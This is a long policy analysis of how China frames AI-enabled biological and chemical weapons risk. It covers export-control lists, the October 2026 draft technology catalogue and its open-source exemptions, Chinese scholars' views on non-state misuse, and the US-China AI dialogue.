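The export-control system depends on the exporter knowing the buyer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of strangers may download them, and none signs an end-user certificate. A regulator could argue that the developer should have known somebody would misuse the model, but this would stretch a rule written for particular sales.

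Besides its list of controlled items, the Ministry of Commerce keeps two lists of foreign buyers. Chinese companies may not sell dual-use items to organisations on the control list, and must take extra care with those on the watch list. On 24 February 2026 the ministry added 40 Japanese organisations to the two lists (Jiang and Xiong, 2026, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*). It put 20 of them on the watch list because it could not verify their end users and end uses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities*.

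These checks also serve purposes unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the ministry restricted dual-use exports that might strengthen Japan's military in any way. In June it barred such exports to ten American organisations, several of them drone makers. Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ministry cited national security and "international obligations such as non-proliferation". The choice of companies suggests a concern with ordinary military strength, although drones can carry many kinds of weapons.

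Trade bargaining also affects the controls. In 2025 China announced broad new export rules, including controls on foreign companies using Chinese rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. After talks with the United States, it suspended the rules until 10 November 2026, according to Chambers (2026), a legal guide. A milder power of this kind remains in the 2024 regulations, under which the ministry "may" require licences for some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese dual-use items. Geopolitechs compares this power with American rules on foreign products made with American technology.

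The weapons controls can be real even though the same system serves other purposes. A licence officer who stops a shipment to a secret weapons programme still does useful work. But a long list of sanctioned companies should not count as evidence that China is strict about biological or chemical weapons.

### The October 2026 draft on AI technologies

China has a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It goes back to 2001 and has often protected industries in which China is strong. The July 2025 revision, for example, added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

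On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to this catalogue. The proposal, Announcement No. 48, covers 23 technologies in AI, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register before they sell ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control.

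The AI items that officials and the press have described address malicious software, but none concerns biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use the malicious-code technology to attack infrastructure, defence or government systems. This is close to an uplift argument, but only for cyberattacks.

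Other items depend on what a model has learned or whom it serves. The ban would cover models trained on "core" national data and high-performing agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government functions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if it met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 computing operations
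- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The first threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. All three measure general power, so small biological design tools would fall below them and below the EU threshold.

The draft sets numerical thresholds for restricting AI agents. One restriction would apply to planning technology that can divide a job into 20 or more steps with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of them. Another would apply to systems in which 60 or more agents work together. As in TC260's chatbot tests, none of the reported figures concerns help with a pathogen.

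### The ban on pathogen technology

The biomedical part of the draft is much more relevant to weapons because it would ban exports of certain technology for working with disease-causing microbes. Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, describes the ban as covering gain-of-function platforms. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, such as infecting a new host or spreading more easily. Scientists do it to understand and prepare for natural outbreaks.

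The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson justified the ban as protecting China's biosecurity and human health. The other biomedical items, in gene therapy and drugs based on small nucleic acids, have a more commercial purpose. Hu Haitao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that the aim was to prevent wholesale transfers in which ownership of a technology leaves China permanently. Zhu Haidan, an analyst at the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, drew the same distinction, telling Yicai that the pathogen item mainly concerned the spread of high-risk technology.

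An export ban applies to any buyer, including a foreign army, a company or a private group. It does not stop the same work inside China, where the Biosecurity Law applies. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover software, although an AI model that predicts which mutations make a virus more dangerous could do part of the same work on a computer. If the ministries classed such a model as pathogen technology instead of AI, the generous exemptions for open-source AI might not apply. The ministries could settle this with one sentence in the final catalogue, which would probably do more to limit biological uplift than anything in the AI items.

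### What the exemptions mean for uplift

The draft restricts powerful models but not most ways of using them. It does not cover AI technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that developers who publish a restricted model in future would get an automatic licence. The Commerce Ministry says the process should be close to "declare and export". Foreign use of a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface would need no licence.

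The table shows what this means for a foreign user who wants a capable Chinese model.

| Route | Under the draft | Who checks the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Download weights that are already public | No licence | Nobody |
| Download weights published in future | Automatic licence for the developer | Nobody |
| Use a chatbot or programming interface | No licence | The company, if it chooses to |
| Install a closed, restricted model on the user's own servers abroad | Licence needed | The ministry |
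| Buy ownership of restricted technology | Licence needed | The ministry |

The checks are in the wrong places to stop AI from helping people build weapons. A novice looking for that help would use a chatbot or download an open model. Hardly any novice would negotiate with a Chinese company to install a closed model or buy the company's technology. The customers who do are mostly businesses and governments that the seller already knows.

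The restriction has little effect on actual models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to 荣, but only ERNIE is closed and therefore fully subject to the restriction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would qualify through its ranking, but its weights are already public.

The exemptions make more sense if the aim is to keep ownership of technology in China. 荣 connects the draft with Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The situations that now require registration, such as selling patents or coming under foreign control, closely match that case. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also presents the draft as part of China's competition with the United States.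 Safety may be one of the motives, but the ministries have done much more to prevent foreign takeovers than dangerous downloads.

The draft could still be useful for safety, because developers would have to file for an automatic licence before publishing a restricted model. China has no such requirement today. The ministries could ask for biological and chemical test results in the same filing and refuse automatic approval when the results are bad. This would fit the Chinese preference for open release, because most models would be approved without delay. The requirement would miss small biological tools unless the final catalogue named them.

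### China's objection to Western export controls

China argues that Western governments abuse export controls to hold back poorer countries and Chinese companies. In the white paper, it accuses "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of science "in the name of nonproliferation". It also opposes using export controls "as a tool for decoupling", meaning separating economies that depend on each other.

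The argument has a basis in the treaties. The BWC forbids members to help anyone get biological weapons, but also gives them a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A country that needs fermentation tanks for vaccines has a fair complaint if a company refuses to supply them because they could also be used to grow a weapon. China has taken this case to the UN General Assembly, first introducing a resolution on peaceful uses in October 2021. The assembly passed further versions in later sessions. China's State Council Information Office describes the later majorities as overwhelming, although more than fifty states, most of them Western or close to the West, voted against the first resolution.

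China mainly objects to small export-control groups and wants all countries to negotiate the rules together. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it only "maintains contacts" with the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological items, and with similar groups for missiles and conventional arms. Members of the Australia Group would answer that they can update a technical list in months, while BWC members have spent five years debating whether to endorse ten principles for scientists. The BWC also has no inspectors, so a licence check at the time of sale may be the only time a government asks how a buyer plans to use the equipment.

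China weakens its general complaint about export controls by building the same kind of system itself. It now restricts exports to Japan on broad military grounds, punishes American companies through its control list and plans to keep its best AI technology under Chinese ownership. The Commerce Ministry says the October draft follows international practice and is not aimed at any country. The first claim is fair, since the United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips.

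The draft shows how China tries to reconcile the two positions. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need technology for training, sharing or joint rule-making, and supported helping developing countries build their own AI. This benefits poorer countries and gives China influence over who receives the technology. Several Western export-control groups similarly make trade easier for members than for outsiders.

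The peaceful-use argument is much stronger against blanket limits on AI models than against narrow controls on their dangerous biological abilities. A clinic in a poor country may benefit greatly from an open Chinese medical model, and very few of the model's users will ever want a weapon. But a model can help a doctor diagnose malaria without being able to help anyone make a virus spread more easily. China has accepted this distinction for pathogen technology, whose export it plans to ban while leaving most medical cooperation open.

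## Terrorism or proliferation: how China frames the threat

Chinese officials do not seem to have settled on one framing of the threat. Their arms-control texts treat weapons of mass destruction mainly as a proliferation problem. China's planned ban on exporting pathogen technology would apply to every foreign buyer, from an army to a lone scientist, while its main diplomatic text on AI names only terrorists, extremists and organised criminals as threats. Although China's AI texts sometimes name terrorists, the measures they propose mostly aim to control weapons knowledge, whoever wants it.

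### The diplomatic texts on AI

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, published on 18 October 2023, the Chinese government called on countries to jointly prevent and combat the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime groups. The clause, which CISS's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) quotes in Chinese, comes at the end of a sentence about using AI for good and obeying international law. It names no weapon, so it applies as clearly to a group that uses AI for recruitment videos or fraud as to one that wants a toxin.

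Two weeks later, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, in Britain. The signatories distinguished "intentional misuse" from unintended problems of control, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration names these fields but not who might misuse AI, while the Chinese initiative names potential culprits but no fields. China's view had not changed between the two texts. It wrote the initiative alone and negotiated the declaration with others, so the initiative is better evidence of how Chinese officials choose to describe the danger.

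Later Chinese plans are more general. In the CISS report, Li Qiang, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law (not the premier), presents two of them as ways to prevent misuse by non-state actors. They are the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. But the measures Li describes, such as a widely accepted safety framework and a mechanism for sharing threat information, would be useful against almost any danger.

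Chinese statements at the United Nations in 2026 have mostly been about subjects other than AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into AI legislation. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. His warning concerns the conduct of states, but not biological weapons.

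### The texts compared

The table lists these documents alongside the laws, guidance and policy papers that deal with weapons. For the long texts, it covers only the parts relevant to weapons or misuse.

| Text | Actor named | Main verb | Remedy | Institution in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law, Chapter VII (2020) | Anyone | Develop, acquire, use | Ban, control lists, monitoring of trade | State Council departments, with the military |
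| Export Control Law (2020) | Any foreign buyer | Export | Licences and end-user checks | Mainly the Ministry of Commerce |
| Tianjin Guidelines (2021) | None | Misuse, proliferate | Training, oversight, codes of conduct | Universities, academies and funders |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Terrorists, extremists, organised criminals | Misuse | Joint action by governments | None named |
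| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | None | Misuse, lose control | Safety testing and shared research | None named |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Non-experts | Misuse | Exclude weapons data, trace end use | TC260, under the CAC |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Extremists and terrorists | Lose control | Exclude weapons data | TC260, under the CAC |
| Arms-control white paper (2025) | Mostly states, sometimes non-state actors | Proliferate | Treaties, verification, export controls | Foreign Ministry, with other ministries |
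| Framework 3.0, aim on catastrophic risks (2026) | None | None specific | Study common guidelines | TC260, under the CAC |
| Foreign Ministry reply (September 2026) | None | Misuse | Framework 3.0, global rules through the UN | None named |

Only two of the ten texts single out terrorists or extremists, and both are about AI. Only the white paper treats states as a danger, and it discusses military AI but contains very little on how AI could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. No row in the table describes a government using AI to build a biological or chemical weapon. This is the most striking gap, because governments have the laboratories, materials and trained staff that terrorist groups usually lack.

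The wording also depends heavily on who wrote the text. Officials who license exports write about buyers, arms-control diplomats write about states, and TC260's drafters write about users and data. Readers would therefore reach different conclusions about how China frames the threat depending on which text they took as the Chinese view.

### The case for terrorism

TC260's revision of its weapons entry is the best evidence for the terrorism framing. In 2024 the committee was concerned about non-experts. A year later it had changed "non-experts" to extremists and terrorists, although the earlier term described uplift better. The change was probably deliberate, since drafters usually think before replacing a broad term with a narrower one.

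The Global AI Governance Initiative also supports this reading, since TC260 presented its Framework as a way to implement the initiative. Wording added in 2025 brought the Framework closer to the initiative's text. The Biosecurity Law has a chapter on bioterrorism, and the measures one would expect against terrorists, such as police supervision of high-level laboratories, are in force. The Commerce Ministry also mentioned "non-state actors" when it explained its proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code.

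Each of these points has a weakness. The initiative does not connect terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The Biosecurity Law's ban on biological weapons applies to everyone, with or without a political motive. And terrorism, extremism and organised crime are stock phrases in Chinese diplomacy, so officials may have added them to an AI text out of habit.

If the threat is framed as terrorism, the agencies that fight terrorism should also be involved. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security has a vice-chair in TC260's working group on AI safety, but neither the police nor the intelligence service is in charge of any text in the table. The Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, who is China's top counter-intelligence official, wrote about AI in September 2026 in a magazine tied to the CAC. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that he described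 six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, meaning hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. According to The Straits Times, he also warned that two advanced American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen was thus at least as worried about foreign rivals as about terrorists using AI.

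### The Tsinghua report on non-state actors

The CISS report that quotes the initiative is the fullest Chinese discussion of how terrorists and criminals might misuse AI. Six academics wrote a chapter each. The report followed talks in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. The Foreign Ministry and other parts of the government commission research from CISS, so officials may well read its work, but the chapters are not government policy.

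Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, comes closest to the usual account of uplift. Xiao writes that a model can condense expertise and gather scattered information, which lowers the skill needed for dangerous experiments, though it will not give a group a new weapon overnight. Xiao considers CBRN misuse less likely than cyberattacks or disinformation but much more severe. The chapter cites an early OpenAI test on chemistry and the study by Brent and McKelvey on biological weapons, and acknowledges that evidence of actual misuse is still at an early stage.

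Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wrote the chapter on terrorists. Almost all its cases are about propaganda, recruitment or planning. For example, supporters of the Islamic State's branch in Khorasan circulated a video with an AI-generated newsreader after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, and a young Englishman who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 had spent weeks confiding in a chatbot. Sun judges that terrorists' use of language models is still scattered and experimental. Sun warns in general terms that models make chemical and biological knowledge easier to understand, but gives no case of a group that tried to use one this way. This is a reason to read the clause in the 2023 initiative carefully, because weapons of mass destruction are a small part of what Chinese specialists discuss when they write about terrorists and AI.

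Lu Chuanying of Tongji University explains why misusing AI is attractive. A small group can use open models and commercial services that others paid to develop, leave the victims to deal with the damage, and operate from countries with weak regulation. It is hard to trace, so it need not fear retaliation. Lu warns of bioterrorism, but also writes that AI could help groups develop, transport and deploy nuclear weapons and missiles, and calls the result 军备扩散, "arms proliferation".

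Li's chapter covers China's domestic measures. It defines non-state actors broadly enough to include companies, universities and charities, and lists laws and rules that apply to them, including the Biosecurity Law. Most of the practical examples concern online content. Weibo removes tutorials for illegal AI products, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, stages mock attacks to improve how its model recognises false information. Li also recommends restricting the deployment of high-risk models. None of the corporate examples involves a pathogen or a toxic chemical, which is consistent with China's official chatbot tests, where weapons are also absent.

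Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that the worst dangers arise when several factors combine. In Qi's account, an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only where laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how spreads online. Qi also warns against treating states and non-state groups as separate, because models, data, staff and cloud services move between them.

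Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher, starts from nuclear non-proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states, but the controls that developed around it also made it very hard for terrorists to get nuclear material. Zheng thinks nobody could copy this system for AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to reproduce. Zheng instead proposes a new kind of "non-proliferation" (防扩散) that limits only the most dangerous uses.

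### Where the six authors disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about export controls. Sun wants multilateral controls to cover highly capable models and key equipment, and wants cloud companies to check who is training large models on their machines. Sun cites American rules as an example, but observes that they mainly serve technological competition. The proposal is surprising from a Chinese scholar because the government strongly objects to such controls. Qi would rather strengthen institutions and technical safeguards than broadly restrict the spread of capabilities, and Zheng rejects traditional technology control.

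On open models, Lu proposes minimum international standards for security reviews, and Sun wants governments to hold developers responsible for a model after its release. Xiao thinks the argument between open and closed models is too simple. Closed models are easier to safeguard but concentrate power in a few companies, so Xiao would base release decisions on capability. Under this approach, developers could freely publish a model's general reasoning ability but should restrict models that have shown CBRN-related abilities. Xiao's proposal is close to the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework's approach and more useful than anything TC260 has written about open release.

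They also differ on how to get an agreement. Lu wants a binding convention modelled on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Qi prefers small practical steps, such as China and the United States adopting similar safeguards on how AI models answer chemical and biological questions. Qi's plan is more likely to produce results soon, since BWC members have needed years to discuss a single sentence about the Tianjin Guidelines. Lu's would do more about a developer or country that refuses to take part.

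In a report about non-state groups, Lu, Sun and Zheng often use ideas about proliferation. Lu warns of arms proliferation, Sun proposes export controls, and Zheng borrows from the nuclear treaty. The terrorism and proliferation framings are compatible as they use them, because the spread of a capability lets terrorists acquire it.

### The case for proliferation

The proliferation framing is clearest in the texts on arms control, exports and biology. The white paper's sections on weapons are mostly about states and treaties. Export licensing applies to both government institutes and private firms. The Tianjin Guidelines warn of proliferation but do not mention terrorism.

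Parts of this vocabulary appear in the AI texts. The first Framework uses "dual-use items" and "end use", the second includes the warning about control regimes, and the third uses the word 扩散 ("spread" or "proliferation"). One could reasonably conclude that China is extending its non-proliferation policy to a new technology, and that the terrorists mentioned in 2025 are just one kind of recipient.

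The main objection is that the texts use the borrowed terms without adopting the remedies that go with them. TC260 does not propose a treaty, licences or inspections for models that contain knowledge about weapons. The October 2026 draft on technology exports does use licences, but none of its reported AI items concerns biological or chemical weapons.

The texts that propose treaties and inspections contain little about AI as a route to these weapons. The proliferation framing therefore describes China's policy on weapons very well, but applies to its policy on AI-assisted weapons mostly by analogy.

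### Knowledge out of control

The 2025 weapons entry may define the threat by loss of control rather than by actor. Its heading is about losing control of "knowledge and capabilities", and terrorists come up only late in the entry. On this reading, the danger is that knowledge spreads beyond the places where the authorities could supervise it, and terrorists are one example of who might acquire it.

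The actor that TC260 names has little effect on its advice about training data. The committee changed the actor between the first two editions, but the recommendation on data stayed almost word for word the same. If TC260 had written "hostile states" or "disgruntled chemists" in 2025 instead of terrorists, developers would still have to keep weapons data out of their training sets. The actor matters more in the white paper, because China would have little reason to ask for inspections of other governments' biological facilities if the danger came only from terrorists.

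Lee's account of Chinese politics offers a possible reason. Lee writes that Americans tend to argue about safety and speed, while the main tension in China is between speed and control, because the Communist Party worries that AI could weaken its command over information, data and social order. An internet regulator with that outlook might treat a recipe for a nerve agent as one more kind of information outside its control. Lee does not make this argument about weapons, so it is only a suggestion, but it is consistent with the CAC overseeing both censorship and the Framework.

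Not every Chinese statement about control counts as support, though. When Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", the worry was that machines will stop obeying people. That is different from a chatbot explaining a toxin to a terrorist, since the chatbot is obeying its user. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, shows how easily the two concerns can be confused. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay warned that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in the nuclear and biological fields, among others.

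The control reading explains the second edition of the Framework better than the alternatives. It explains the 2023 initiative poorly, because the clause there concerns only actors, not knowledge. It also makes the countermeasures look weak. If the danger is that knowledge escapes, it escapes when a model's weights are published, and Chinese rules are weakest on release.

### Why name non-state groups?

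No Chinese document explains why officials named terrorists and criminals in some AI texts. The reasons given below are inferred from the officials' interests and from what Chinese scholars have written.

Terrorists are a convenient subject for diplomacy because no government defends them. Zheng argues openly that the subject suits talks with the United States because both countries face the same threat, the issue is technical and has little ideological content, and neither side would have to limit its own AI development. Qi likewise writes that cooperating against terrorists would not be a concession to a rival. American officials have reasons to think the same way, and in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described the purpose of AI talks in terms of non-state actors.

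Naming terrorists as the threat also avoids awkward questions. A Chinese official who warned that governments might use AI to design pathogens would invite questions about China's military laboratories, which the United States already accuses of suspicious toxin research. A warning about terrorists does not require China to admit anything or accept inspections. If this is a motive, American and Russian officials would share it.

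China may also have an economic motive for framing the threat as terrorism. If the danger comes from certain malicious people, governments can pursue them and still let the technology spread. Treating the spread itself as the danger makes it easier to justify restrictions on chips and models, and China would be among the first countries hurt by them. Pakistan, which often works with China on these subjects, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

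Chinese officials may also name terrorists simply because they sincerely fear them, or because an earlier document named them. The white paper shows that China is willing to talk about states, at least in the case of the United States.

Whatever the motive for leaving states out, a policy aimed only at terrorists would do nothing to stop governments from misreading each other's intentions. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy, argues that a state's intentions matter more than its tools and are very hard to read from outside. If Americans talk about keeping a decisive lead in AI and shutting China out, Chinese leaders may suspect them of wanting better biological weapons too, and prepare accordingly. Each side's defensive research would then look threatening to the other. Paxton offers no evidence that this has happened with AI, but the two governments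 already accuse each other of secret biological work and could easily make this mistake.

### A direct question to the Foreign Ministry

After the Foreign Ministry's daily briefing on 15 September 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons, according to Beijing Daily. This gave the ministry an opportunity to choose between these framings. In the same question, the reporter asked the ministry to say more about American technology executives who wanted to slow down AI development.

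The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke about misuse in general terms and pointed to Framework 3.0. The full reply, as printed by Yicai, does not mention biology, weapons, terrorists or proliferation. Guo said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments should improve measures against loss of control, and that a few countries or companies could not find an effective solution alone. The last remark was probably a response to the American executives.

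Guo also said that China takes seriously the "intrinsic and derivative" risks of AI, terms that Xi had used in July. TC260's scheme has a third category between these two, application risks, and the committee put weapons there in its first two editions. Little can be concluded from Guo's omission of this category, because he promised to prevent abuse in the same sentence and the pair of terms has become a set phrase. Still, the standard official formula on AI risk has no obvious place for biological weapons.

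The reply is weak evidence that the ministry has no view, because spokespeople often use prepared language when they have to cover two subjects in one answer. It is better evidence that the ministry had no agreed public wording on AI and biology ten months after the white paper mentioned AI and chemicals. The ministry could have answered the question by repeating either TC260's line about terrorists or its own position on the BWC.

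### From Geneva to the September summit

Chinese and American officials held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial talks that Brookings and CISS began in 2019 helped prepare for that meeting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The official talks then stopped for about two years.

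The talks resumed as a result of President Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, when the two governments agreed to start an AI dialogue. Bessent said the purpose was to stop the "proliferation" of advanced models to non-state groups, which combines the proliferation and terrorism framings. AI Safety in China noted that the Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

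On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report on trade, mentions AI in a single sentence at the end and does not list the topics discussed. China's Commerce Ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

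Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. On 26 September, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

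During the visit Xi called for the two countries to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Neither government promised to slow down, test or restrict anything. The agreement is still worth having, because a channel set up before a crisis is much easier to use than one set up during it.

There has been little public news since. On 2 November Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, an opinion article, described the talks as a formal bilateral mechanism and said the two countries had made more progress than expected. On 24 November Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. The article's caption still gave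 November as the date of the next meeting. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or whether the incident channel is working yet.

### Is biological misuse on the agenda?

The published terms of the September agreement do not mention biological weapons, and neither government has publicly put biology on the agenda. The terms are broad enough to include it, because a "dialogue on risks" could cover almost anything and Bessent's stated aim in May would apply to a terrorist group with a biological design tool. Press reports relayed by The Wire China listed three AI topics for discussion at a summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and non-state actors' misuse of open-source tools. The last topic could include biological misuse or hacking, and recent events make hacking the more likely subject.

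Specialists have argued that biology would suit these talks well. An expert panel for ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* put AI-enabled CBRN threats, biosecurity controls on models and the risks from non-state actors among the most feasible and valuable topics, because officials can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practices that would cover weapons-related misuse but not export controls or open-source policy. Leaving those subjects out would make the talks easier to hold, but it would also exclude the release of model weights, the decision that most affects who can misuse a Chinese model.

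Chinese specialists have been somewhat less specific. Before the May summit, Xiao mentioned biosecurity as one of the fields in which AI gives non-state actors new means of attack, and suggested joint exercises and a channel for incidents. Sun listed terrorist misuse among possible topics. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave a longer list of high-risk subjects, from cyberattacks to nuclear command, but it did not include biology. Biology does come up in the unofficial talks. R. David Edelman, an American who has taken part for seven years, discussed shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva*.

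In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety unless the United States combines a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure on export controls. Such pressure might persuade Chinese officials to negotiate, but it would also strengthen their suspicion that non-proliferation is an excuse for holding China back. Pressure is probably unnecessary on biological misuse, since a pathogen released by a terrorist would threaten China as much as anyone.

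The choice of negotiators may be a bigger obstacle. The officials who led the New York talks deal with finance and trade, so they are well placed to bargain over chips and tariffs, but they do not usually work on pathogens or the BWC. To discuss biological misuse seriously, the two governments will need to bring in people from their health ministries, arms-control departments and the laboratories that test models.

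At the Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that countries start with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. China and the United States could sign such a ban without giving up much, because the BWC already forbids its members to make these weapons by any method. The useful part of Amodei's proposal is the next step, in which governments would develop ways to verify each other's promises. China has asked for verification in biology for decades and the United States has resisted it, so this disagreement might make an agreement on AI harder to reach than their shared fear of terrorists suggests.

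The incident channel could be useful sooner, but only if the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. Suppose an American company finds that a user in China has spent weeks asking its model how to make a virus more dangerous. If the user seems to be an extremist, both governments want an arrest and have good reason to share what they know. If the user works at a state institute, an American warning amounts to an accusation, and Chinese officials may deny it and ask how the company knew. In the first days, nobody may be able to tell which kind of user it is.

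A definition based on what the model did would avoid much of this difficulty. The two sides could agree to notify each other whenever a model gives someone substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, without first deciding whether that person is a terrorist, a government scientist or a careless student. TC260 has already described the danger in roughly these terms, as knowledge and capabilities that have got out of control, so Chinese negotiators could accept the definition without adopting an American framing.
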